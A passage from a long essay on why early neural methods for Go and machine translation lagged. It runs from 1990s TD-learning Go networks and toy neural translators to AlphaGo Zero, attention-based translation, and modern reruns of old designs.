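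They then made three changes. The first was to share weights across the board, since a pattern of stones usually means much the same in one place as in another. In a convolutional layer, as this design is now known, the hidden unit at point (a, b) computes

h(a, b) = tanh( c(a, b) + Σ w(i, j) · x(a + i, b + j) ),

where x is +1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 for an empty point, and the sum runs over the surrounding area. The weights w are the same everywhere, so whatever the network learns about a shape in one corner applies across the whole board. Only the constant c differs from point to point, which lets the network allow for the edges. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. It is symmetrical around zero, so swapping the colours of all the stones and the player to move reverses the evaluation.

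The second change was to have the network predict who would own each point at the end of the game, instead of only the final score. The value of a position was then the sum of these predictions. Stones mostly stay where players put them, so the final board shows which areas went well for whom. A 9×9 game gave the network 81 results to learn from instead of one. Tesauro had estimated how many games a network needs by comparing the information in each result with the number of weights. By that reasoning, both changes should speed up learning, because each game supplied more information and the network had fewer weights.

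The third change was to train against other players. The networks first trained on a few thousand games of random moves, then played Wally, which made some of its moves at random. As a network improved, Wally made fewer random moves, so the two stayed evenly matched. Networks that played only Wally eventually became too specialized and got worse against Many Faces, so the researchers switched one to Many Faces after about 2,000 games. That network, which had fewer than 500 weights and looked only one move ahead, could reliably beat Many Faces after another 1,000 games.

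A network with the new design that trained only against itself narrowly surpassed Wally after 3,000 games, while the plain network, trained the same way, needed 659,000. Neither network trained against the better opponents, so the new design's shared weights and local predictions together cut the number of games by a factor of about 220.

Anyone who read these results soon after TD-Gammon had good reason to expect rapid progress. A tiny network had discovered its own features and beaten a commercial program that contained years of expert work. Better design had made learning two hundred times as fast, and the researchers had a list of further improvements to try. The learned weights were a suitable starting point for training on the full board, and internet play was producing a growing supply of recorded games. Go also had no program comparable to Deep Blue in chess that a learned program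 would have to catch up with.

The victory over Many Faces came against a weakened version of the program. The researchers' longer account, *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), reports that they set Many Faces to skill level 2 or 3 out of 20, which essentially switched off its deep lookahead. The result was a fair comparison of two ways to judge a position, but it was little evidence of how the network would have done against the full program. The networks also played worse after the opening, when the fights became more complicated.

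A training game on the full 19×19 board needs roughly 90 times as much computing as one on 9×9, unless the program takes shortcuts. The full board has about 4.5 times as many points, and the number of moves to try, the time each evaluation takes and the length of the game all grow by about that factor. Schraudolph used shortcuts, but *Nici Schraudolph’s go networks* (2000) reports him as saying that the networks were still too slow for 19×19. The project stopped for lack of time.

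### NeuroGo

Markus Enzenberger, in Munich, built more knowledge into his network, NeuroGo, from the start (Enzenberger, 1996). NeuroGo treated each connected set of stones and each empty point as a single unit. Three hand-written modules supplied the knowledge. One described each unit, for example by its liberties and whether a ladder could capture it. Another determined which units were close enough to affect each other, and the network had connections only between those. The third identified some stones and territory that were certainly safe and overrode the network's prediction for them.

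This design let the network learn a rule such as "a group with two eyes cannot be captured" for groups of every shape at once. The network trained by TD learning on games against itself, again predicting the owner of each point. After about 4,500 games, it matched Many Faces at skill level 8 of 20 on the 9×9 board. The 1994 network had beaten only level 2 or 3, and only after training against Many Faces.

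By 2003, Enzenberger had a version of NeuroGo that also predicted eyes and which stones would connect. It used the predicted connections to pass information between distant parts of the board. Schraudolph and his colleagues had proposed something similar but never built it. In his 2003 paper, Enzenberger rated the better of his two networks as comparable to a 13-kyu program, though he tested it on the small 9×9 board. With alpha-beta search added, NeuroGo equalled GNU Go, a free hand-built program, on that board.

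The best hand-built programs were probably stronger than NeuroGo, but their grades are hard to determine. Handtalk's handicap games in 1997 suggested 6 kyu. According to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, the winning program, Wulu, then lost three games to local dan-level youngsters despite receiving nine handicap stones. Those losses suggest it was weaker than about 8 kyu. In 2003 a leading program, Go++, received nine stones and beat a 5-kyu amateur, which a 13-kyu program could have done. So NeuroGo may have been only a few grades behind, but the leading programs achieved their results on the full board.

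Hand-built programs were no longer improving quickly either. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* notes that their algorithms gained little from faster processors. Around 2003 a learned method seemed very likely to overtake them, but another approach did first.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) wrote that searching the whole board was not possible in Go and that knowledge-based programs were very difficult to improve. They explored an alternative called Monte Carlo Go, in which the program plays a position out to the end many times with random moves and counts how often each side wins. This needs no evaluation function, because a finished board is easy to score. It also accounts for distant stones, since they are still there when the random moves reach them. Bernd Brügmann had shown in 1993, a year before the Salk Institute researchers published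 their network, that a program could play passably this way. By 2001 a very simple program of this kind could beat far more complex ones on the 9×9 board.

Random playouts have an obvious weakness. If a move works unless the opponent finds the one correct reply, random opponents will usually miss the reply and the move will look excellent. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári published a way to combine playouts with a tree, and a French group developed a closely related method at about the same time. The program stores the results for every move near the top of the tree. To start each new playout, it goes down the tree, picking at every step the move with the highest value of

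w/n + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of earlier playouts through that move, w is how many of them the player to move won, N is the number of playouts through the position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. When it leaves the stored tree, it adds one position, plays randomly to the end and updates the counts along the path.

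Here is an example with invented numbers and c = 1, after 100 playouts.

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, even though it has the worst record, because ten playouts are weak evidence. If C keeps winning 40% of the time, its total falls below B's after ten more playouts and the program switches to B. The program uses the same rule to choose the opponent's moves, so once it finds a strong reply, it soon concentrates on that reply, and the move that depended on a mistake loses its good record.

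Monte Carlo tree search played better on faster processors, and programmers could split the search across many machines. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) reports that their program MoGo was the first to reach dan level on the 9×9 board. In 2008, running on an 800-node supercomputer and given a nine-stone handicap, MoGo beat a professional on the full board. By 2010 the program Zen was ranked 3 dan on the online KGS Go server. In 2012 it reached 6 dan in fast games and beat Masaki Takemiya, a top professional, with a handicap of only four stones.

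The leading programs had gained about a dozen grades in six years. A network that could have matched the champion program of 2003 would have been far behind the best programs by 2012. The new search programs also came to use learning, even though their basic search needed hardly any Go knowledge. Crazy Stone, for example, learned from expert games how much weight to give thousands of local patterns, and used those weights to choose which moves to search.

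Some researchers continued with the older approach. *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks* (Blair, 2009) describes a network trained by TD learning and self-play. It played 860,000 training games in five days on an ordinary desktop computer, but it had only 714 adjustable weights, hardly more than the network of fifteen years earlier. The extra computing power had gone into more games rather than a larger network. Blair, one of the two researchers behind the hill-climbing experiment in backgammon, submitted the paper to a journal, which rejected it.

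### Predicting expert moves

Other researchers trained networks on experts' moves, much as Tesauro had with Neurogammon. This was easier than learning from results, because every position in a recorded game comes with a correct answer. By the 2010s, researchers had tens of millions of such examples.

*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reviews the earlier attempts. A 2003 network chose the expert's move 25% of the time and always lost to GNU Go. In 2008, Sutskever and Nair trained a convolutional network with one hidden layer that chose the expert's move 34.6% of the time, or about 37% when they combined several networks. That roughly matched the best pattern-based methods, but none of these predictors played well. Much of the accuracy came from knowing the previous moves, since experts often reply close to the last stone. Without that information,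 one of Sutskever and Nair's networks fell from 34.6% to 21.8%.

Clark and Storkey used an eight-layer network and deliberately left previous moves out of its input, so it had to judge the stones on the board. It correctly predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games and 44.4% in games from KGS. Without looking ahead, it won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. They estimated its strength at about 4 to 5 kyu. Training took four days on one graphics card.

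In the same month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reported a larger network, with 12 layers and 2.3 million weights, in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on 27 million positions using 50 graphics processors. They also tested smaller networks, so their results show how prediction accuracy related to playing strength. The number of filters is the number of different patterns each layer can detect.

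| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The smallest network was about as accurate as Sutskever and Nair's 2008 combination, but it lost almost every game. An increase of about ten percentage points in accuracy was enough to win most of them. Researchers who looked only at playing strength would have seen little progress until shortly before networks overtook GNU Go, although prediction accuracy had been rising for years. Accuracy was still an imperfect guide to playing strength. Clark and Storkey's network predicted fewer moves than the second network in the table but beat GNU Go more often, possibly because it could not rely on the previous moves.

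The largest gain in the table came from widening a three-layer network, so depth mattered less here than in speech recognition. Larger networks also benefited less from built-in knowledge. Constraining the weights to match the board's symmetries, an idea from the 1994 paper, raised accuracy from 43.3% to 44.3% in a small three-layer network but made no real difference in a larger six-layer one.

Without search, Maddison and colleagues' full network won almost half its games against MoGo running 100,000 playouts per move. It won only 11% against Pachi, a stronger program, running the same number. They noticed the network sometimes misjudged whether large groups would live, which playouts handled well. When they used its predictions to guide a tree search with 100,000 playouts per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

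### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

David Silver and Aja Huang, who co-wrote that paper, led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo. It had a 13-layer policy network that predicted 57% of expert moves. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained a value network on the improved copy's games to estimate the probability of winning from any position.

The value network did the same job as the network Schraudolph and his colleagues had built, and it was the hardest part to train. When DeepMind trained it on all the positions from human games, it memorized the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result, so each extra position adds little new evidence. DeepMind solved this by taking one position from each of 30 million self-play games, after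 which both errors were about 0.23. A university group in the 1990s could not have generated that many full-board games.

In AlphaGo's tree search, the policy network suggested which moves to examine. The program then scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. AlphaGo played much better with this average than with either one alone, so playouts were still useful. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, using 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

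AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games and no playouts. It trained a two-output network through self-play, as AlphaZero later did in chess. Its only inputs were the stones in the last eight positions and the colour to play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

DeepMind also tested which changes to the network had helped by training four designs on the same self-play games. Using residual layers, which add their input back to their output and so make very deep networks easier to train, raised playing strength by over 600 rating points. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97 games in 100. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600 points, even though it made move prediction slightly worse.

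To test the value of human data, DeepMind also trained the same kind of network to imitate expert games instead of learning from self-play. The imitating network was stronger at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win, though it remained worse at predicting human moves. Human games had therefore been a shortcut, which was valuable in 2014 because nobody had a method or the computing power to do without them.

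### What was new since 1994

| | 1994 network | AlphaGo Zero (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shared across the board | yes | yes |
| Main input | stones | stones |
| Predictions | owner of each point | winner and next move |
| Training games | 3,000 on 9×9, some against other programs | 4.9 million on 19×19, all self-play |
| Hidden layers | 2, side by side | about 40, one after another |
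| Weights | under 500 | over 20 million |
| Search | one move ahead | Monte Carlo tree search |

The first rows show that much of the basic design already existed in 1994. The great increase in size required methods for training deep networks and hardware that did not exist then. The main new idea was to have search and learning improve each other. AlphaGo Zero's search usually found better moves than its network suggested, so the network could learn from the search, and the improved network made the next search better. The 1994 network could learn only from game results and its own later predictions.

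Search was less essential after training. DeepMind rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 points with search and 3,055 without it. Even without search, it was over 1,000 points stronger than Crazy Stone, one of the best programs before AlphaGo. But its network had learned from millions of moves chosen by search, so this result does not show that a network could have become that strong without search during training.

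AlphaGo Zero also left out one of the best ideas of 1994, which was to predict who would own each point as well as who would win. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, restored ownership prediction as an extra training target and learned faster as a result.

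## Why did the neural translators of the 1990s stay on toy tasks?

Nobody tried the two neural translators of 1997 on newspaper articles or other ordinary text, whereas the Go networks of the 1990s at least played against the programs they might have replaced. The better documented translator worked on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of about 30 words, and its successor seven years later handled fewer than 200.

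### Two designs from 1997

Forcada and Ñeco divided translation between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector, that represents everything it has read so far. If x_t is the t-th word in numerical form, the vector after that word is

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}).

After the encoder reads the last word, the vector has to represent the whole sentence. The decoder uses it to produce the first word of the translation and a new vector, then uses that vector to produce the second word, and so on. Earlier translators of this type had a separate encoder and decoder for each language, and their builders had to find a way to connect the two. Forcada and Ñeco decoded the source sentence's vector directly into the other language, which made training easier. They reported success on simple translation tasks.

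In *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal used an Elman network, which is recurrent like ABBOT's speech network. It had one input unit for each source-language word and one output unit for each target-language word. It began producing the translation before it had received the whole source sentence, and at each step its input was a window of up to 14 source words.

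The sentences described circles, squares and triangles of various sizes and shades. A harder version of the task also added and removed shapes. Predicting the next word was about as difficult as choosing among three equally likely words.

The comparison method was a finite-state model, a set of states connected by arrows. The program translates by following the arrow for each source word and writing the target words attached to that arrow. An algorithm infers the states and arrows from sentence pairs. The table gives the percentage of 6,000 Spanish test sentences that each method translated into exactly the expected English.

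| Task | Training pairs | Best finite-state model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing shapes | 500 | 18.9 | 86.7 |
| Describing shapes | 1,500 | 58.7 | 97.9 |
| Also adding and removing shapes | 500 | 1.1 | 53.1 |
| Also adding and removing shapes | 3,000 | 48.7 | 98.4 |

On the simpler task, a network trained on 500 pairs did about as well as a finite-state model trained on 5,000, although neural translators later became known for needing more data than other methods. But the network for the harder task had 80,360 connections, and training took days or even weeks, compared with minutes for the finite-state models.

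### Why the early networks did not grow

Casañ and Castaño (1999) pointed out in *Distributed representation of vocabularies in the RECONTRA neural translator* that giving each word its own unit works for 30 words but not for a whole language. The largest 1997 network had 140 hidden units. With 30,000 words in each language, the same design would have needed about 59 million connections into the hidden layer (14 × 30,000 × 140) and another 4 million out of it, nearly 800 times as many in total as the 1997 network had. The hidden layer would surely have had to grow too.

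The remedy was to represent each word by a pattern across a few dozen units. Casañ and Castaño (2004), in *Generación automática de codificaciones de vocabularios para Traducción Automática mediante Redes Neuronales*, tried this on sentences that a departing hotel guest might need, such as requests for the bill. The task had 178 Spanish words, 140 English words and 5,000 training pairs. The network translated 90.4% of new sentences exactly with hand-designed word patterns, but at most 73.1% with patterns that another network had learned. The translator kept confusing words with the same function, especially the days of the month.

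Recurrent networks also had trouble learning from distant words. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a factor at each step back through the sentence. The slope of the standard sigmoid function is at most 1/4, so with a connection of weight 1 the signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its size after ten steps. Castaño's networks avoided the problem by not tracing errors back through the loop. This worked well on short sentences, where the window of neighbouring words supplied much of the context needed.

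A good solution appeared in the same year as the two translators. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM) has units with gates, which are small learned controls. In the form that later translators used, a unit's memory changes by

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t,

where g_t is the new information and the gates f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1. If f_t stays at 0.99 and i_t near 0, the unit still holds 82% of its memory after 20 words, and the error signal passes back along the same path with the same small loss.

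In *Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn (2017) blames the long delay on a lack of computing power. Training on enough text to get beyond toy examples took far more than was available, he writes, so researchers abandoned the idea for almost two decades. The explanation is convincing, though "abandoned" is a little strong given the hotel experiments of 2004. Data was probably a smaller obstacle, at least for French and English, since by 1993 IBM had trained its statistical translators on more than a million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament.

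I don't think this method ever looked ready to win, and its promise in 1997 is visible mainly in hindsight. Its one clear advantage was that it learned toy languages from few examples, and the evidence after 1997 was not encouraging. The share of perfect translations fell from about 98% to 90% when the vocabulary grew from 30 words to 178, even with hand-made word patterns. Finite-state translators had meanwhile handled a hotel task with about 700 words.

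### Phrase-based translation

While the neural translators stayed small, phrase-based statistical translation became the standard method. Its training program first estimates which words correspond in each pair of sentences, then fills its scored dictionary with pairs of phrases that translate each other. A phrase here is any short sequence of words, even if it isn't a grammatical unit.

To translate, the program divides the source sentence into phrases, looks up their translations and tries different orders. It rates each candidate x by

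score(x) = Σ_j λ_j h_j(x).

One h_j measures how well the phrases match, another uses a language model to measure how fluent the result is, and others cover things such as reordering and length. The program chooses the weights λ_j that give the best translations of a separate set of sentences.

Translated word for word, the Spanish sentence "mi vuelo lleva retraso" becomes "my flight carries delay". If the program has also stored "lleva retraso" as a phrase meaning "is delayed", it can produce "my flight is delayed". In this invented example, the first translation has a phrase score of −1.5 and a fluency score of −6, and the second has scores of −2 and −3. With weights of 1 for the phrase score and 0.5 for fluency, the totals are −4.5 and −3.5, so the program chooses the second, higher-scoring translation.

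Phrase-based systems improved as collections of text grew. They learned phrase pairs from translated sentences and used the much larger supply of untranslated text to improve the language model. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reports that each doubling of the training data raised quality by a roughly fixed amount. The systems became useful for getting the gist of foreign documents and for speeding up professional translators' work.

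According to Costa-jussà, the networks that researchers added to these systems from 2006 were at first language models. An ordinary language model counts exact word sequences, so many examples of "the flight is delayed" do little to help it predict "the train is delayed". A network can learn similar representations for "flight" and "train", so examples containing one word can also improve its predictions for the other.

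The main difficulty was the amount of computation in the output layer. To turn its scores into probabilities, the network had to add up a term for every word in the vocabulary, for each word of text. Researchers limited the vocabulary or found training methods that avoided the sum. Networks brought large improvements in public evaluations, but Koehn recalls that other groups adopted them slowly because of the computation and because many lacked graphics processors or experience with them. An influential 2014 model by Devlin and colleagues also gave the network part of the source sentence as input, and greatly improved an already very strong phrase-based system.

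### The encoder–decoder returns

Kalchbrenner and Blunsom (2013), in *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models*, returned to the idea of translating from a vector for the whole sentence, without phrase pairs or word alignments. Their model predicted human translations better than earlier alignment-based models did, with a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among) more than 43% lower. But when Kalchbrenner and Blunsom used it to rescore a conventional system's candidate translations, it only matched a state-of-the-art system. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) likewise used an encoder and decoder inside a phrase-based system, to score its phrase pairs.

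Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, then had networks write the translations themselves. One LSTM network encoded the sentence as a vector c, and another wrote the translation using

p(y_1, …, y_n | c) = Π_t p(y_t | c, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

so each new word depended on the source sentence and all the words written so far. In a footnote to *Making sense of neural machine translation*, Forcada (2017) calls this approach "coincidentally similar" to the one he had proposed with Ñeco. The next table compares its scale with the largest network of Castaño and her colleagues, whose design was less similar but whose size is on record.

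| | 1997 network | 2014 network |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about 30 words | 160,000 English, 80,000 French |
| Sentence pairs | 3,000 | 12 million |
| Weights | 80,360 | 384 million |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 4 to encode, 4 to decode |
| Training time | days to weeks | about 10 days |

The training times are similar because the 2014 network ran on eight graphics processors. Training it on one would have taken more than a month, and on an ordinary processor it might have taken years, judging by the speed-ups of up to 70 times that Raina and colleagues measured in 2009.

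Sutskever and colleagues found that the network learned much better when it read the source sentence backwards. This puts the first source words next to the first words of the translation, so backpropagation can connect them easily, and the network can then learn the connections between later words. Reversing the source raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation.

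### Attention and word pieces

The encoder still had to fit every sentence into a vector of the same length, whether it had five words or fifty. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, removed this limit with attention. Their encoder keeps a vector h_j for each source word, which also reflects the words around it. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each h_j and gives it a score e_ij. The decoder then uses the weighted average

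c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik).

For example, if three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder draws mostly on the first word but still uses the others. Because the weights vary smoothly, backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model, and nobody has to mark which words correspond. When the network with attention translated "European Economic Area" into French, it gave the most weight first to "Area", then to "Economic" and then to "European".

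Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 in a direct comparison, and further training brought it to 28.5. The conventional system, Moses, still led with 33.3. Much of the gap came from rare words, since the network had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language and replaced all others with an "unknown" marker. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for Moses.

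Word pieces largely solved that problem. The program builds a vocabulary of common words and fragments, then spells rarer words with the fragments. In an example from Koehn and Knowles, their neural system had never seen the German word "choreographiertes" in training, but it split the word into "chore", "ograph" and "iertes" and correctly wrote "choreographed". The phrase-based system left the word in German. The method sometimes produces a wrong translation, which is harder to notice than an untranslated word. For "einkesselte", meaning "surrounded", the neural system wrote "stabbed".

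The scores below are for the English–French test from the 2014 WMT shared task.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network with attention | 28.5 |
| One four-layer LSTM translator | 30.6 |
| Moses, phrase-based | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM translators combined | 34.8 |
| Moses, rescored by the five LSTM translators | 36.5 |
| Best earlier result | 37.0 |
| Google's system, 2016 | 41.2 |

The combination of five networks had neither attention nor word pieces, yet it beat a phrase-based system and handled long sentences well. So gated units, data and computing power were enough for the old design to match an ordinary phrase-based system. Beating the best systems took further inventions. Google's 2016 network combined attention with eight layers in each half, according to *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017). Its four-point lead is approximate, because BLEU scores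 depend on details of the calculation. For example, Sutskever and colleagues calculated a score of 37.0 for an entry whose official score was 35.8.

### The crossover and the need for data

The lone neural entry in the 2015 shared task lost, but in 2016 neural systems won for almost every pair of languages. Another advance that year helped them make use of untranslated text, which had been an important strength of phrase-based systems. Researchers had a network translate text in the target language back into the source language, then paired each translation with its original as extra training data.

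Neural translators did not win in every use. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based translators from English to Spanish on amounts of text ranging from about 0.4 million to 386 million English words.

| Training text (English words) | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system took the lead at about 15 million words. From 24 million words to the full collection, it gained about 1.4 points each time the data doubled, compared with 0.9 for the phrase-based system. A language model trained on another 2 billion words raised the best phrase-based score to 30.4, still slightly below the neural system's.

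With little data, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. With the smallest training set, it turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. Neural systems also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In a separate German–English test, a neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9 on legal ones, while a phrase-based system with the same training scored 10.2.

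Östling and Tiedemann (2017), in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, also found that phrase-based translation was still better for small collections of text. But when they added word alignments to guide the order of translation, their neural system produced acceptable output with only 70,000 words of training text, where a standard neural system failed completely.

Two years later, *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019) showed that much of the problem had been poor tuning, because earlier researchers had used settings suited to large collections of text. Sennrich and Zhang trained German–English systems on transcripts of TED talks, using as few as 100,000 English words, and adjusted the network step by step.

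| System trained on 100,000 words | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 |
| Neural, with settings similar to those of 2017 | 0.0 |
| With newer network design and training methods | 7.2 |
| With fewer, shorter word pieces | 12.1 |
| With smaller training batches | 12.4 |
| With more words and units randomly left out during training | 15.9 |
| With further tuning | 16.6 |

A smaller vocabulary of word pieces helped because each piece then occurred more often in the training text. Randomly leaving out words and network units during training made it harder for the network to memorize its few examples. The tuned neural system beat the phrase-based one at every training-set size tested, up to 3.2 million words. It also scored higher on Korean–English, with 10.4 BLEU against 6.6.

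The threshold fell from 15 million words to 100,000, a factor of 150, although the languages and kinds of text were different and the phrase-based system had no extra text for its language model. The apparent need for data had depended heavily on how people trained the networks. But a score of 16.6 is still poor, because real speech is much harder to translate than an artificial task. The 100,000 words came from 5,000 sentence pairs. Casañ and Castaño had used the same number for their artificial hotel sentences, and their network got nine out of ten translations exactly right.

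In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which uses attention instead of a recurrent loop. Forcada noted that it seemed to match the earlier networks with a fraction of the computing. In 2025–2026 the strongest general translators are large language models built on the same principle. They learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages, and translated sentence pairs are a small part of their training data. Smaller networks trained specifically for translation remain common where speed and cost matter.

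## Would the old methods have won with modern computers and data?

Koehn blamed slow computers for the long delay in neural translation, and the same explanation fits much of the delay in speech recognition and Go. But the networks of the 1990s may also have had too few examples to learn from, and researchers may have lacked ideas, such as attention, that faster hardware could not replace.

An ideal test would train eight versions of a system, covering every combination of old or modern design, old or modern amounts of computation, and old or modern amounts of data. If the old design beats the incumbent with modern computation and the old amount of data, slow computers caused the delay. If it also needs the modern amount of data to win, a lack of data contributed. If it still loses with both, an idea was missing. The incumbent should get the same extra resources in each comparison, because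 phrase-based translators and Gaussian recognizers also improved with them.

The causes of the delay can overlap. More data does little for a network too small to absorb it, and the speech networks that Robinson and colleagues trained improved steadily only when network and data grew together. The question of what share of the delay each cause explains may therefore have no single answer. Each experiment below tests only some combinations of these causes.

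### Rerunning old digit networks

The clearest reruns of old experiments use handwritten digits. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a small convolutional network to read digits from American postal codes. The network had 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later collection of digits, to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

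Karpathy then varied methods and data separately while keeping the network about the same size. The table gives the number of misread images.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Methods of 2022 | 32 | 24 |

Modern methods reduced errors more than a sevenfold increase in data did. The largest single gain, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the training images by up to a pixel, which is partly a way to create more data. Most of the remaining gain came from dropout (randomly leaving out units during training) and a better way of adjusting the weights. Together these changes nearly quadrupled training time. On the 1989 workstation, training would have taken about 12 days instead of three, which would have been feasible for LeCun's group.

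Using more computation to run the old methods over the same images more times brought no substantial improvement. But Karpathy did not test a larger network, where the extra computation would have been most useful. He did try a miniature version of the Transformer, one of the most important later ideas, and it could not match the old convolutional design at roughly the same size.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained fully connected networks by ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, without convolution or pretraining. Such networks had been among the first methods tried on MNIST, but more complicated ones had since overtaken them. At the start of each pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and distorted all 60,000 training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

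| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Error rate on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 23 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 44 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 67 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 115 | 0.35% |
| 9 (narrower) | 8.9 | 108 | 0.44% |

The best earlier error rates were 0.39%, for a convolutional network with pretraining, and 0.40%, for one without. The plain network misclassified only four or five fewer images than these, which could easily be luck, but it had clearly caught up. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* that a group of these plain networks voting together reached 0.31%.

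The graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Training the best network on the ordinary processor would have taken about six months. On a late-1990s processor, which Cireşan and colleagues estimated was at most a twentieth as fast, it would have taken about ten years. Backpropagation was already available when MNIST was new, but nobody could have obtained this result then. The experiment does not show that faster computation alone was enough, because the distorted images, made with a technique from 2003, also increased the amount of training data.

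### Recurrent networks against Transformers

Language modelling allows a more direct comparison between an old design and its successor. Researchers have trained the recurrent LSTM and the attention-based Transformer, which is twenty years newer, on the same text.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made an early comparison between LSTMs and Transformers of the same size. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but they did worse on later words, where there was more preceding text to use. This is probably because an LSTM has a fixed-size memory, a limit that attention avoids.

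Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap changes with scale. They trained networks of about 1.6 to 29 million weights on web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. For the best networks at each training budget, the results closely followed

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α),

where L is the average error in predicting the next word or word piece, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gained more from each increase in computation.

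Setting the two curves equal gives the computation each model needs to reach the same error. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or roughly C^0.39, where C is now the Transformer's computation, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a ratio of about 77.

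The same curves meet at around 10¹³ operations, which a good workstation of the mid-1990s could perform in a few days. This is far below the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, together with Karpathy's failed miniature, the low crossing point suggests that someone who invented the Transformer in 1997 might have seen no reason to prefer it.

Other recent work is more favorable to the old design. An ordinary LSTM must finish one word before starting the next, which leaves most of a graphics processor's capacity unused. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats all the steps as one large system of equations and solves them in parallel. Its LSTM variant, adapted to make this practical, trained successfully with 7 billion weights and often outperformed a Transformer of similar size. As the networks grew, the gaps between designs stayed about the same.

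*M²RNN* (2026) attributes most of the plain LSTM's weakness to its small memory. An LSTM stores a list of numbers, while many newer recurrent networks store a table of them. Lengthening the list is impractical because the number of connections grows with the square of its length. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a redesigned LSTM could outperform Transformers trained with the same amount of computation. Its recurrent step needs less computation than attention, so the network can be larger for the same total.

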